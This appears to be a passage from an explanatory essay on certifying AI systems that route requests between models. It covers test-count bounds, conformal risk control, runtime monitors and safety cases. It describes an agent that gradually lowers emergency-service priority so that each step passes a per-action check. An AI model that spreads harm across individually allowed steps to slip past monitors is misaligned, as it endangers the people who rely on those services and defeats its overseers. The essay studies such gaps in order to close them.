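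CertMoE needs about 1,200 masked copies per sentence, and a certificate covers only one label. To certify a chatbot's answer, a developer would need something similar for every token it generates. Wang and colleagues suggest this as future work.

### A joint bound for 20 routes

Statistical bounds don't require knowledge of a model's internals, so they are easier to extend to a whole product. Suppose a system has 20 routes and the tester wants 95% confidence that every one fails less than 1% of the time. Running 299 tests without a failure is enough for a single route, but doing the same on each of the 20 routes isn't enough for the whole system. A route that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests, so if all 20 routes were that bad, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

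The usual remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the routes, which gives each a 0.25% chance of error. The chance of at least one error is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. The number of clean tests per route is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(0.05/20)}{\ln 0.99} \right\rceil = 597$$

That makes 11,940 tests in all. The cost per route grows slowly, by about 69 tests each time the number of routes doubles.

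In return, the joint bound remains valid when traffic moves between routes. The system's failure rate is the average of the routes' rates, weighted by traffic, so if every route's rate is below 1%, the system's rate is too. The bound would still hold if an outage sent half of all requests to the fallback, as long as the requests on each route still resembled those in the tests.

But a system would have to be extremely good to pass. If every route had a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, the system would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through all 11,940 tests without a failure. A realistic plan has to allow some failures. With about 1,350 tests per route, each route can have up to four failures and still support the claim, and the same system would pass about 78% of the time.

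Several kinds of change can invalidate the result:

- **Inputs:** If users start to ask longer questions on a route, the old tests no longer represent its traffic. The benchmark studies of safety routers showed how much performance can change with new categories of request.
- **Components:** If the 20 routes combine five models with four tools, replacing one model makes the evidence for four routes out of date. Repeating those tests takes 2,388 runs.
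- **Router:** Retraining the router can change the inputs on every route, so all 11,940 tests need repeating. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of its usual requests. If a new router adds requests on which it fails 20% of the time, and these make up a tenth of its traffic, its failure rate rises to 2.45%.

If a developer fixes each failure and reruns the same prompts until they all pass, the final score shows only that the repairs worked on those prompts. To establish a new bound, the developer has to test the repaired system on new prompts.

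### Conformal risk control

A developer who can't afford thousands of tests per route may settle for a bound on the average risk. Conformal risk control provides one by adjusting a threshold on labelled examples. Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, apply it to a router that can send a query to several models and combine their answers. A higher threshold *λ* lets more models answer, so it can only reduce the number of queries for which no correct model is included. If *M*(*λ*) counts these misses among *n* labelled queries, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

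$$\frac{M(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where *α* is the permitted risk. With 999 queries and a limit of 5%, up to 49 misses are acceptable. The extra 1 treats the next query as a miss, to allow for the uncertainty about it.

The method guarantees that the expected miss rate on a new query is at most *α*. It makes no assumption about how the models work, but it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold increases, and exchangeable data, meaning the labelled queries and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Exchangeability holds if the queries are all random draws from the same traffic. It fails if users' questions change over time or someone writes queries to exploit the router.

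Agents are particularly hard to certify because each step depends on the previous ones. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) proposes a method for moving individual agent steps to a larger model, but it claims no conformal guarantee because it has not verified exchangeability across steps. *Taming Variability* (2025) leaves changes in inputs and prompts, as well as dependence over time, to future work.

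The guarantee also depends on what counts as a loss, so two systems with the same advertised risk of 5% can give users quite different guarantees. Hao and colleagues count a query as a success if any selected model has the right answer, even if two wrong models then outvote it. *CopRoute* (2026) similarly defines risk as the chance that all the models called are wrong. *CRC-Router* (2026), designed for medical systems, instead limits how often the system accepts a wrong finding. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) limits wrong answers directly when a router chooses between a small model and a larger one that reasons at length. That method stayed within its error limit in every reported setting and used 12–19% less computation than choosing between the models at random.

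An average over all inputs can also be misleading about the inputs a router selects. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studied routers that use a simple model when they predict it will do almost as well as a complex one. The simple model tends to receive the inputs on which that prediction was too optimistic. In one setting with a 20% limit, a method whose guarantee covered all inputs exceeded the limit among routed inputs on 15 of 23 datasets, while a method that calibrated the routing decision exceeded it on two. *LEC* (2025) found that two models need jointly calibrated thresholds for a guarantee to cover errors among the answers the whole system accepts.

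Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divide a cascade's risk among its stages. A cheap model answers first, and the query moves to a more expensive model if the first model's confidence is too low. A stage's contribution to the risk is the share of all queries that it accepts and gets wrong. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. Only one stage can accept a query, so the contributions add up to the risk of the whole cascade. The developer can split a total risk budget among the stages and check each one on separate data.

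This shows which stage causes a failure. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the stages' contributions added up to 18%, within the total budget of 25%. The third stage still failed its own check because it made 11 errors on 384 queries, and its share of the budget allowed only 10.

The budgets in these experiments were very large. The researchers tried budgets in steps of five percentage points, and the table gives the smallest one at which the cascade passed. It also compares the cascade's accuracy at a 45% budget with that of its middle model alone.

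| Benchmark | Smallest passing budget | Cascade accuracy | Middle model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 35% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 30% | 75.3% | 86.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 40% | 65.0% | 69.3% |

The middle model was also cheaper on all three benchmarks, so a developer would have done better without a cascade here. The certificate shows that accepted errors stay within a budget, but it doesn't show whether routing is worthwhile.

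The guarantee also doesn't cover answers from the fallback, because no stage has accepted them. A cascade that accepted nothing and sent every query to an inaccurate fallback model would have a certified risk of zero. In the experiments, the cascade rarely needed its final fallback. Sun and colleagues leave controlling accepted and fallback answers jointly to future work. Errors at a rarely used stage also barely change the total, so this kind of budget can't replace a separate bound for each route.

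### Rules enforced while the system runs

Control engineers often can't verify a complex controller in advance, so they add runtime assurance. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a decision module monitors it. The decision module hands control to a simple, verified controller before the machine enters a state from which that controller could no longer recover.

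For example, suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 20 metres per second and its verified backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 20<sup>2</sup>/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the switch to the backup controller takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres first, so the trigger has to act at least 50 metres from the wall. With a trigger at 45 metres, the drone hits the wall even though the backup controller brakes as verified.

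The trigger therefore needs its own tests. Testers have to check that it acts early enough, that its sensors measure distance correctly, and that the backup can take over from any state in which the trigger might act. They also need to measure how often it acts without cause, because operators tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. By the calculation for a single route, a trigger has to catch all of 299 varied violations to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

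Claude's safety fallback has a similar structure, with a classifier triggering the switch. But the backup, Claude Opus 4.8, is a large language model whose behaviour nobody has verified, so switching to it doesn't provide the Simplex guarantee. A fixed refusal message would be closer to a verified backup, but much less useful.

For the example assistant, a short program could check every file the document search tries to open against the files the user has allowed. If a file isn't allowed, the program would block the search and return a fixed message. This would prevent the leak on every route, including the one where the search cuts off the reasoning model's long query, without anyone having to find the fault first. It works only if the program gets the user's restriction directly, because if it read the restriction from the shortened query, it would fail in the same way as the search.

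Harm that builds up over many actions is harder to block. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues point out that current runtime guards mostly check one action at a time. They describe an agent that manages a mobile network and gradually lowers the priority of emergency services. Every step passes its own check, but together the steps break the rule on how quickly the emergency network must recover. If each step cut capacity by a permitted 5%, ten steps would leave about 60%. A monitor could prevent this by tracking the total, but someone has to write the rule that limits it, and in a system with several agents the monitor needs access to all their actions.

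Rules can also replace the learned router. Lotfi and colleagues cite a recent approach in which developers write routing rules in a deliberately limited language. A compiler can then prove, for all possible inputs, that the rules cover every case and never conflict. The proof needs no margin or Lipschitz constant. But if a rule sends biology questions to a certain model, a classifier may still have to decide which questions are about biology, and the proof doesn't cover its mistakes.

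### Aviation software, the EU code and safety cases

Aviation has the most explicit coverage requirements. DO-178C, the 2011 guidance that regulators accept for airborne software, sets them according to the worst harm a failure could cause.

| Worst effect of a failure | Required structural coverage |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | Statements and decisions |
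| Major | Statements |
| Minor or none | None |

The strictest level uses modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the assistant switches to its fallback if a classifier flags the request, the user has reached a limit or the first model has failed. Four tests are enough, one with none of these conditions true and one with each true alone, whereas testing every combination would take eight. Even this level doesn't require developers to test every path.

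DO-178C has no provisions for learned routers, and applying its coverage criteria to one would achieve little, because a handful of inputs could cover all the code of an MoE layer while most experts never run. Its process for dealing with unexecuted code would transfer better. Developers derive their tests from the system's requirements, and if those tests leave some code unexecuted, they have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there. Developers of a routed system could be required to explain every untested route in the same way.

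Companies can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter commit to considering the architecture and other software a model may be integrated into, and to testing the model with tools similar to those it will use in practice. This is broad enough to include a router, but the code has no separate requirement for routers and no measure of route coverage. A company could therefore test each model thoroughly with realistic tools and still have no results for the router that chooses between them. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

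Safety cases, which come from safety-critical industries, are more flexible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI made full safety cases a long-term goal because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

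According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. They therefore don't apply to a router that chooses between finished models in a product. Some of the measures, such as tamper-proof records of agents' actions and a monitor that can automatically pause a run, would still help with routed systems.

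In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external deployment. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. Those protections could include a router, but a review organised around one model can easily miss risks that arise only when several models work together.

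A safety case could address this with a claim about each route. For the example assistant, the developer would need to provide test results for all eight routes or explain why any route needs none. In the invented month of logs, three routes that handled 43,400 requests had no tests, so the argument would be visibly incomplete. The case would also need to list the changes that require new evidence, such as a retrained router, a replaced model or a different usage limit.
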